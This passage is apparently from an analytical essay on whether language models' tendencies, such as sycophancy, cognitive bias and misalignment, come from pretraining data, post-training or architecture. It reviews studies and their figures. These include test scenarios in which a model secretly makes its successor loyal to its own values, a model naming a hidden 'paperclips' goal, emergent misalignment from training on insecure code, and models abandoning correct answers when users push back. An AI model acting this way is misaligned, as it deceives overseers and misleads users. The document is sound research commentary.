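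These results show that different post-training recipes produce different patterns from the same base model. The sibling models differed in data and methods as well as seed, so we can't tell whether runs vary by chance. Repeating Tülu 3's post-training with a new seed might produce almost the same pattern.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning alone

The base model's behaviour predicted the finished model's much better when developers skipped the example conversations and preference pairs. Five versions of Olmo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each rewarded for a different kind of task. The next table gives the share of the remaining error that the base model's pattern removed, using all 13 remarks with which Huang and Cai pressured the models. The plain format labels each speaker "User" or "Assistant", and the chat format adds the special markers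 that finished assistants use.

| Training after the base model | Plain format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 94% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 91% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 81% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning on a mixture | 58% | 16% |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 33% | 5% |
| Full post-training, Instruct | 9% | 2% |
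| Full post-training, Think | 4% | 3% |

A likely explanation is that rewarding a model for correct proofs or working programs does little to change how it responds to disagreement. Training it to follow instructions affects how it treats users more directly, and of the five, that is the case where the base model predicted least. Huang and Cai didn't test this explanation. The figures are also lower in the chat format, so the exception is much weaker in the format people actually use.

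### Deferring to a claim and dropping an answer

Yao and colleagues found a form of sycophancy in which the base model was a better guide. They separated how strongly a claim influences a model from how firmly the model holds its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model's lead is

$$\text{lead} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{claimed answer})$$

The push is how much the claim reduces that lead. A model switches to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In a made-up example, a base model with a lead of 1 would switch after a push of 1.5. If post-training raised the lead to 6 and the push to 4, the finished model would keep its answer, even though the claim influenced it more.

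Post-training made the models' leads about two to twenty times as large, so finished models often switched less than their base models even though they gave the claim at least as much weight. The ranking of the claims hardly changed. Yao and colleagues compared claims in pairs, such as one from a professor and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 cases, the claim with the stronger push in the base model also had the stronger push in the finished model.

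Some of this effect has nothing to do with trust. A sentence saying only that an option was on the list had between half and all the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as that sentence.

The base models poorly predicted whether the finished models would keep an answer once they had given it. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer, but when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the finished models dropped over half of the correct answers they held least firmly. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

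Planted answers may not be the only reason Huang and Cai found more yielding before post-training. They also based their main figure on users who named the opposite verdict. When users only expressed doubt, Huang and Cai's results were closer to those of Yao and colleagues. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect of doubt was −0.03 after 2,000 steps of mid-training and reached 0.17 only after another 2,000. Yao and colleagues also found that naming an alternative had a larger effect than expressing doubt alone.

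### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, attribute models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgement, such as anchoring. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. They scaled the difference between the average answers to run from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

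They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two instruction datasets that developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, a method they call cross-tuning, and scored each resulting model on 32 biases. Scores should have been more similar among models that shared a dataset if the instruction data caused the biases, or among models that shared a pretrained start if pretraining caused them.

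To compare the two groupings, they used the silhouette score. For a model whose average distance is $a$ to the others in its group and $b$ to those in the other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping captures almost no structure. They calculated it from the 32 overall scores and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios.

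| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data in both comparisons, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But even the higher scores are close to zero. Another of the paper's measures implies that the choice between OLMo and T5 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the 32 scores. The two models also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining data alone caused the differences in their scores.

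Testing the base models' behaviour would not have revealed these biases in advance. One test measured whether the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of a logically valid argument. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 showed almost no bias, scoring 0.04 and −0.03 respectively. After fine-tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Pretraining had disposed the two models to respond to fine-tuning in opposite ways.

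### How both findings can be true

Huang and Cai emphasise post-training while Itzhak and colleagues emphasise pretraining, partly because they made different comparisons. Suppose that a finished model's score on some test depends on its base model $b$ and its post-training $t$:

$$y_{bt} = \mu + \alpha_b + \beta_t + \gamma_{bt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_b$ is the effect of the base model, $\beta_t$ is the effect of the post-training, and $\gamma_{bt}$ is any effect specific to the combination. Itzhak and colleagues varied both the base model and the post-training, and found that $\alpha_b$ mattered more than $\beta_t$. Huang and Cai compared siblings that shared a base model, so $\alpha_b$ could not explain any difference between the siblings.

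The two studies also covered different training. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their own models by training a small set of added weights, and they used only instruction data. They therefore couldn't have observed the effect of preference training, when much of the pattern of yielding formed in several of Huang and Cai's models.

Averages also seem to change less in post-training than details do. For example, OLMo 2 1B's overall stereotype score didn't change after pretraining, whereas the questions on which a model yields change almost completely. The cross-tuning results fit this pattern. Grouping models by pretraining gave nearly four times the silhouette score of grouping them by instruction data for the 32 overall biases, but only about twice the score for individual scenarios.

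An early check might therefore give a developer a fair estimate of how biased or compliant a model will be overall. It would be much less reliable for predicting a specific behaviour, such as whether the finished model will abandon a correct allergy warning.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Pretraining could also affect how a finished model changes later. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims that aligned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

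Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses text, since a model that predicts a dataset well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a small alignment dataset $D_2$, and someone then adds a little unrelated data. The model gets worse at compressing both, and Ji and colleagues derive that

$$\frac{\text{rate of decline on } D_2}{\text{rate of decline on } D_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

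up to a constant factor. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger, the model loses its alignment roughly a thousand times faster than its pretraining. They compare this to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

The derivation assumes that the model learns from all the data as a single pool. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining, and recent training can affect a model far out of proportion to its share of the data. Ji and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is a different assumption, about how probability is distributed within each dataset.

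In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved checkpoints a third of the way through, two-thirds of the way through and at the end. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones (backwards). The training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a dataset of general instructions, for example, it was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. The smallest difference was 0.1719 backwards against 0.1721 forwards.

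That result is consistent with a pull towards pretraining, but it has simpler explanations. The loss could be lower because the later checkpoint had more training on this kind of text, or because the earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to predict.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

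This is good evidence that a small amount of harmful data can undo alignment, but weaker evidence that models return to their pretraining behaviour. The later data explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so a fall was likely even if models have no tendency to return. If the models were simply returning to the base model's behaviour, they should also have approached the same level, but those trained on more good examples ended up lower than the rest.

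Further training doesn't always return a model to its base model's behaviour, either. In most of the models Huang and Cai studied, reinforcement learning after preference training left the pattern of yielding largely unchanged. In OLMo 2 32B, reinforcement learning created most of a pattern that the base model had lacked. A more direct test of elasticity would be to fine-tune aligned models on neutral text and measure whether their answers become more like the base model's or merely less consistent.

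## Is any stage of training free of data, design and later learning?

Ji and colleagues treat the base model as a resting state when they say that a fine-tuned model returns to its pretraining behaviour. Others look for a resting state earlier, in the first checkpoints or in the random weights. A neutral state would not depend on the training data, the developers' choices or anything the model learns later. No stage of training meets that standard. The untrained network comes closest, but it has no tendencies that anyone would call good or bad.

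### How text reaches an untrained network

The random weights contain no text, but developers use text to build the language model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A common method starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs together in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words usually end up as one token and rare words as several.

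The tokeniser gives an untrained network a slight head start in English. If the network spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, its loss is 10.8 per token. English text has roughly four characters per token, so the loss is about 2.7 per character. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 26 letters and a space has a loss of $\ln 27 \approx 3.3$ per character. Neither network has been trained, so the first predicts English better only because of its tokeniser.

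The untrained OLMo 2 1B scored low on sentence pairs about religion, probably because of token lengths. That score would then reflect how common each religious group's name was in the text used to build the tokeniser.

Developers can also put word counts into the network directly. In many designs, the last step in computing a token's logit is to add a constant, the output bias $b_i$, to a part that depends on the context. Developers usually start this constant at zero or leave it out. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, set it to the logarithm of the token's frequency $f_i$ in the training text. If the rest of the network gives every token the same score, softmax then yields

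$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ln f_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ln f_j}} = f_i$$

so the network predicts each token at its true frequency before the first training step. An ordinary network takes hundreds or thousands of steps to learn this. The counts are usually free, because developers often compute them when they build the vocabulary.

Meister and colleagues compared ordinary translation models with models whose output bias started at the word counts, using five random seeds for each setting. The models given word counts translated about as well as ordinary models or better on five of six datasets, and they improved faster early in training on five of six. The output bias hardly moved during training, whether it started at zero or at the word counts, so ordinary models must store word frequencies elsewhere in their weights.

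A preference for common words can thus exist at step 0 in one network and appear only around step 1,000 in another, and in both cases it comes from the training text. Finding a tendency in an untrained network doesn't prove that it is independent of data. Few current models use this method, according to Meister and colleagues, so checking the output bias of a step 0 checkpoint will usually rule it out. The tokeniser's influence is harder to avoid.

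Developers' choices also shape the untrained network. Teney and colleagues suggested that ReLU, residual connections and normalisation may have become popular because they worked on real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* raises a similar concern about transformers. Engineers designed them for language, with an attention mechanism that can link words far apart in a sentence, so they may favour some kinds of grammar even if nobody programmed in any grammatical rules. Starting weights can also carry information from data, as in Bencomo and colleagues' networks with prepared weights, but ordinary pretraining starts from random numbers.

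### What a base model has read

Data affect a model's weights from the first training step, which in Pythia uses about two million tokens. By the end of pretraining, a model has been trained on a great deal of text about people and about AI.

Tice and colleagues built a filter to find text about AI, including stories about sinister machines such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3 per cent of their pretraining data. The filter matched words from a list, so some of that text probably had little to do with AI, but even a fraction of it would give a model many examples of how people expect AI systems to behave.

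In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, describe a test of its assistant Claude Opus 4. They asked the model how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, stopping just before it named a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". In a well-known thought experiment, a misaligned AI turns the world into paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in later training rewarded this goal, so it probably came from the model's pretraining text.

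Pretraining text can include accounts of earlier chatbots and text they wrote, so what one model learns in post-training can reach a later model during pretraining. Tice and colleagues deliberately added such text. They used six existing models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to generate nearly 15 million documents about AI behaviour, and mixed these into the text for new models. A tendency that the new models picked up in pretraining may have begun in the post-training of the older ones.

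### Reading an early checkpoint with later tools

A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so later learning can't affect how it behaves. Later learning can still affect what researchers conclude about the checkpoint, because they often use finished models to write the questions, judge the answers and decide which traits to look for. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions in Tice and colleagues' misalignment test.

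A newer instrument can validly measure an early checkpoint, but researchers may look only for traits that the finished model has. If an early checkpoint had a tendency that disappeared during training, they would have no label or steering direction for it. A search that starts from the finished model will therefore make development look more continuous than it was.

Developers' plans for later stages also affect earlier ones, as when Tice and colleagues gave their base models practice with multiple-choice questions.

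The 2026 study *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained language models to move through a maze of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Some squares earned a reward and others a punishment. The researchers then compared the models' activations as they approached each kind of square and extracted one direction for reward and one for punishment.

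The two directions were nearly opposite, and both affected behavior unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and go back on their own reasoning. It also raised the probability of words for failure and impossibility. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. The researchers call this a functional welfare axis, an internal estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals. They do not claim that the models feel anything.

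The researchers also used the directions they had found in the trained models to steer models "before any maze training", and the same effects appeared. They conclude that the axis existed before the reinforcement learning, which then made use of it. This is a reasonable conclusion about maze training, but the models had already been pretrained on text with many descriptions of success and failure, and at least one was a fully trained assistant.

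The axis can't exist in the same form in an untrained network. One of its effects is to favour words for failure, and a direction extracted from an untrained network would favour an arbitrary set of tokens. To find out when the axis forms, researchers would have to repeat the steering at checkpoints throughout pretraining. Even then, they would be looking for a direction they had identified with the help of later training.

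### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether a base model's tendencies depend on its training text. Their four models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on, and each test question offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' goals.

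Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, the researchers removed the text their filter had flagged and repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference. For two others, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

They wrote those documents to match 2,671 of the test questions, with about 2,800 documents for each question. Claude had based these questions on articles and podcasts. A model could do well on these questions by recalling similar stories. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook material and had no matching documents.

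| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples worked just as well on the unmatched questions, so the model hadn't only memorised stories about particular scenarios. The bad examples had no effect on the unmatched questions. But Claude wrote both sets of questions, and they share a format, so the result doesn't show how the models would act in a realistic task.

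An inability to understand the questions can't explain why the model trained without text about AI scored lower. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, and the filtered model's score moved away from 50 per cent.

Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. A difference of 36 points is very unlikely to come from the random seed, given how little seeds changed overall scores in other studies. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is less certain. The error bars measure variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs.

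All four models then had the same post-training on example conversations and preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the model trained with good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time, so the gap between them had shrunk from 36 points to 25. The model trained with bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, though it had started out more misaligned. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they didn't test this.

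The good examples also worked late in training. When the researchers added a tenth as many near the end of base training, the base model changed even more than when they spread the examples throughout. After post-training, the early and late versions were close, at 13.2 and 15.2 per cent. A tendency acquired very late can therefore still be strong in a base model and survive post-training.

None of the four scores is the model's natural level of misalignment. Even the model with little text about AI in its training data was trained on what people write about loyalty, ambition and self-preservation. That text led to its 22 to 31 per cent on questions about an AI.

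### Is good behaviour the default?

Other writers are more optimistic about what models learn from human text. In the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, Harry Law argues that pretraining gives a language model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas such as help and harm relate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Law accepts this as a point of logic but thinks it misleading for language models, because people write for a purpose. Someone who makes a promise takes on a commitment, someone who is accused is expected to reply, and someone who offers an excuse admits that there was a rule to break. Law argues that a model can't predict such text well without learning these relations. On this view, post-training then selects from what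 is already there, so we should expect partial alignment by default.

Law cites a comparison of how well base and post-trained models predicted thousands of people's decisions in strategic games. When the games had many rounds, so that players could reward or punish each other's past moves, base models predicted people better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Post-trained models did better when there was only one round. This supports the claim that base models learn how people treat each other. But a model that predicts how people behave won't necessarily behave well, and people in these games also retaliate.

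In reply to this kind of objection, Law concedes that a perfect simulator of human morality need not be moral, just as an actor who can play a saint need not be one. Law claims that the simulator has learned the structure that makes post-training work. Law also writes that models "inherit all of us", including the habit of cutting corners under pressure, and that the normative prior depends on the makeup of the training text. "Default" here means typical of models that learn from human writing, not independent of data.

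The essay names two observations that would count against its thesis. The first is that base models respond no differently when the framing of a prompt changes. This is a weak test, because any competent predictor of text responds to framing. The second is that developers could align an agent that had never learned from anything human as easily as they align a language model. This test is more demanding, and it would vary the data, which is the only way to find out what the data contribute.

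*Are base models aligned by default?* tests part of Law's argument on five base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The experiment used 28 scenarios in which a user asks an AI for something harmful, such as a fraudulent email from a bank. Each prompt ended with "I would choose to", and the experimenter compared the probabilities of verbs such as "refuse" with those of verbs such as "help". The refusing verbs' share rose with model size:

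| Model size (parameters) | Share for refusing verbs |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 37% |
| 4 billion | 55% |
| 8 billion | 67% |
| 14 billion | 76% |

The largest model gave sharply different answers when the prompt described the speaker as moral than when it described the speaker as immoral. Its answers without any description were closer to the moral ones.

The result fits Law's prediction, but the larger models may simply be better at recognising text about chatbots. People use the phrase "a user asks me to" to describe conversations with chatbots, which are known to "refuse" or "decline" harmful requests. The listed verbs together received only 15 per cent of the largest model's probability, and most of the rest went to words such as "do" and to punctuation. All five models came from one family, so the experiment shows how the tendency changes with size but not whether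 it depends on the data. The experimenter also doubts that a preference between verbs amounts to a moral disposition.

### Characters learned from text

According to the persona selection model, the base model has no single default character, and post-training selects a character and adjusts it to be the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that if training rewards an answer, the model becomes more likely to write the kind of character who would give it.

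This explains emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code, and the models began to produce text expressing a wish to harm people. In most writing, someone who secretly sabotages code is malicious in other ways too. The same training had no such effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, because following a user's request doesn't suggest malice.

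Marks and colleagues explain that the characters come from the training text. They contrast language models with networks that learned chess and Go from random weights, without any human games. Those networks pursued a goal very effectively but had no human characters to draw on. They also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, which would be pointless if the text didn't shape the characters.

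One part of Marks and colleagues' argument could still concern the model itself. They think networks tend to reuse existing machinery instead of building new machinery for the same job, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. That would be a learning disposition that could exist whatever the training text was about. They present it as likely but do not test it directly.

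They also report an experiment comparing an assistant with its base model. In the prompt, a user offered two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and said that a coin toss would decide between them. Each model then had to continue the user's message by supplying the result. In one example, the assistant gave the side for the preferred task a probability of 88 per cent and the other side 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

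The base model therefore lacked at least this preference, and post-training must have produced it. But the researchers had chosen the tasks to suit the finished assistant's preferences, so a base model with quite different preferences could have looked just as indifferent.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent morality, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they extracted a direction from a model's activations on short scenarios, much as researchers extract a persona vector. They then measured how far the activations for Reddit posts pointed in each direction and compared the results with human labels for the posts.

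Yu and colleagues used seven base models and seven assistants from American, French and Chinese developers. The models separated the five concerns in line with human judgements. Yu and colleagues conclude that this structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires it. As a further check, they split the directions into smaller features and had GPT-5.1 describe what each one responded to, so here too a later model helped to interpret earlier ones.

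The same distinctions appear in models from several developers, so they don't depend on one company's methods. But all the models were trained on large amounts of human text, so these distinctions are again defaults in the sense of being typical. As with persona vectors, a model can represent a distinction without tending to act on it.

### What "innate" could mean

Biologists and philosophers have had the same difficulty with the word "innate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes a survey by Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson, who found 26 definitions in the literature and thought only eight worth keeping. They warn against assuming that a trait that meets one of the eight definitions also meets the others. For example, a trait can be present at birth and still be very sensitive to the environment. It would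 be a similar mistake to assume that if a tendency appears early in an AI model, it will last or doesn't depend on its training text.

Dupre explains in *Innateness and Language* that everyone in the debate over innateness now accepts that learners start with some structure rather than as blank slates, but they disagree about whether any of it is dedicated to a particular subject, such as grammar. The same question applies to claims that AI models are deceptive by nature. Hubinger's argument, for instance, relies on a general preference for simple solutions, not on a mechanism specific to deception.

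A preference for common words shows how the main accounts of innateness differ. Ordinary language models acquire it in about the first thousand training steps, while Meister and colleagues' translation models had it from the start.

The philosopher Richard Samuels holds that any account of innateness must treat innate traits as unlearned. By that standard, the preference isn't innate in an ordinary model, which learns it during training. It is innate in Meister and colleagues' models because training didn't put it there, even though the developers got every number by counting words in the training text.

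Samuels defines a trait as innate if it is psychologically primitive, meaning that psychology has to take it as given and can't explain how the organism acquired it. But psychology also can't explain why the personality of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his brain, and nobody would call his new personality innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must develop under normal conditions. For a language model, the closest thing to a psychological explanation is learning from data, so a built-in output bias would count as primitive, and so would a quirk caused by a hardware fault. The added condition rules out the quirk, but normal conditions are hard to define for a training run because developers change their methods with every model.

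The philosopher Elliott Sober suggests that a trait is innate, for a given set of genes, if it emerges in every environment within some range. Whether a model's preference counts as innate by this definition depends on how the preference is described. A model trained on almost any text will learn to favour whatever is common in it, but it will favour "the" only if the text is in English.

A standard objection to this account is that a trait can be universal because everyone learns it. Everyone believes that water quenches thirst, for example, but only because everyone has drunk water. André Ariew proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that it would develop the same way despite changes in the environment. Testing this requires deliberately changing the environment, not just observing that the trait is common. Chan and colleagues did so by balancing how often countries appeared in the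 training data, and the preference for the more frequent country nearly vanished. The tendency to learn frequencies early may be innate in Ariew's sense, but the particular preferences that result are not.

**Present at the origin.** The Brains Blog's *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution* defines a trait as innate if the organism has it from the beginning or if it is caused by something the organism has from the beginning. Most traits are then partly innate and partly acquired. *Conceived This Way* (2018), the paper behind the post, aims to make the size of each contribution precise. An ordinary model's preference for frequent words would be partly innate, because the architecture helps explain why the model learns word frequencies first, while the training text determines which words it prefers. In Meister and colleagues' models, the preference would be fully innate if the model begins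 once its starting weights are complete, but not if it begins at the random draw, before the developers add the word counts.

Stability is the most useful of these ideas for AI because developers can use it to decide how to remove a tendency. According to The Brains Blog, the distinction between innate and acquired traits shows people where and when to intervene. A developer can test whether a tendency is stable by changing the training text, the seed or the architecture and checking whether the tendency remains.

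### Varying data, seed and architecture

A single model's 45 per cent misalignment can't be divided into a share from its data and a share from its design. An untrained network gives no sensible answer to a question about deceiving its developers, and text does nothing without a network to learn from it. Sober makes the same point about height, which can't be divided between genes and food because neither would produce any height alone. Geneticists instead ask how much of the *difference* between individuals comes from each.

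The answer also depends on which models are compared. On Tice and colleagues' unmatched questions, the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with text about good AI differed by 34 points. The ordinary model and the one trained with extra stories of bad AI both scored 40 per cent, so someone who had trained only those two would conclude that text about AI makes no difference. Researchers who claim that a tendency is stable should therefore state which texts, seeds and designs they tried.

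A good test of where a tendency comes from would be to change the data, the random seed and the architecture separately and see which changes affect it. A tendency that persists through every change could still come from something all the models share, such as the training method or the use of human-written text.

The training texts should differ as much as possible, because most web collections contain the same stories and attitudes. Biologists used to raise animals in isolation and treat any behaviour that still developed as strong evidence of innateness. The closest equivalent for a model is an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove everything relevant to a tendency from the training data and check whether the tendency still appears. Tice and colleagues' filtered model is a partial example, because its training data excluded most text about AI but kept the text about people.

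Linguists already test learners for bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to call a learner biased if it tends to adopt the same hypothesis across many possible environments. By that standard, one study of several kinds of neural network found no bias towards the nested structure of human grammar. Another study trained models on artificial languages, including some with reversed word order, and found that they learned human-like languages more readily. That preference is a better candidate for a property of the architecture, because the researchers changed the language itself.

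It is cheaper to change one factor at a time, but this can give the wrong answer when the factors interact. Suppose that two architectures, A and B, have these rates of misaligned choices after training on two texts (the numbers are invented):

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 20% | 40% |
| Architecture B | 40% | 20% |

Starting from A and text 1, changing either the text or the architecture raises the rate from 20 to 40 per cent. Changing both leaves it at 20 per cent, although a researcher who had tried only the separate changes might expect 60. The averages are also misleading, because they are 30 per cent for both architectures and both texts. Itzhak and colleagues' results show that different pretrained models can respond to the same fine-tuning in opposite ways.

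Covering every combination of three texts, three seeds and three architectures would take 27 training runs. At about 20,000 processor hours per run, as in Tice and colleagues' work, that is about 540,000 hours, compared with 140,000 for the seven runs needed to change one factor at a time. Smaller models would take less computing time, but they may not understand questions about shutdown or deception. Researchers could also save computing time by training one base model and giving copies of it different text near the end, as Tice and colleagues did in some of their experiments. The copies would then share their initial random weights and most of their training text, so a tendency that appeared in all of them could come from either.
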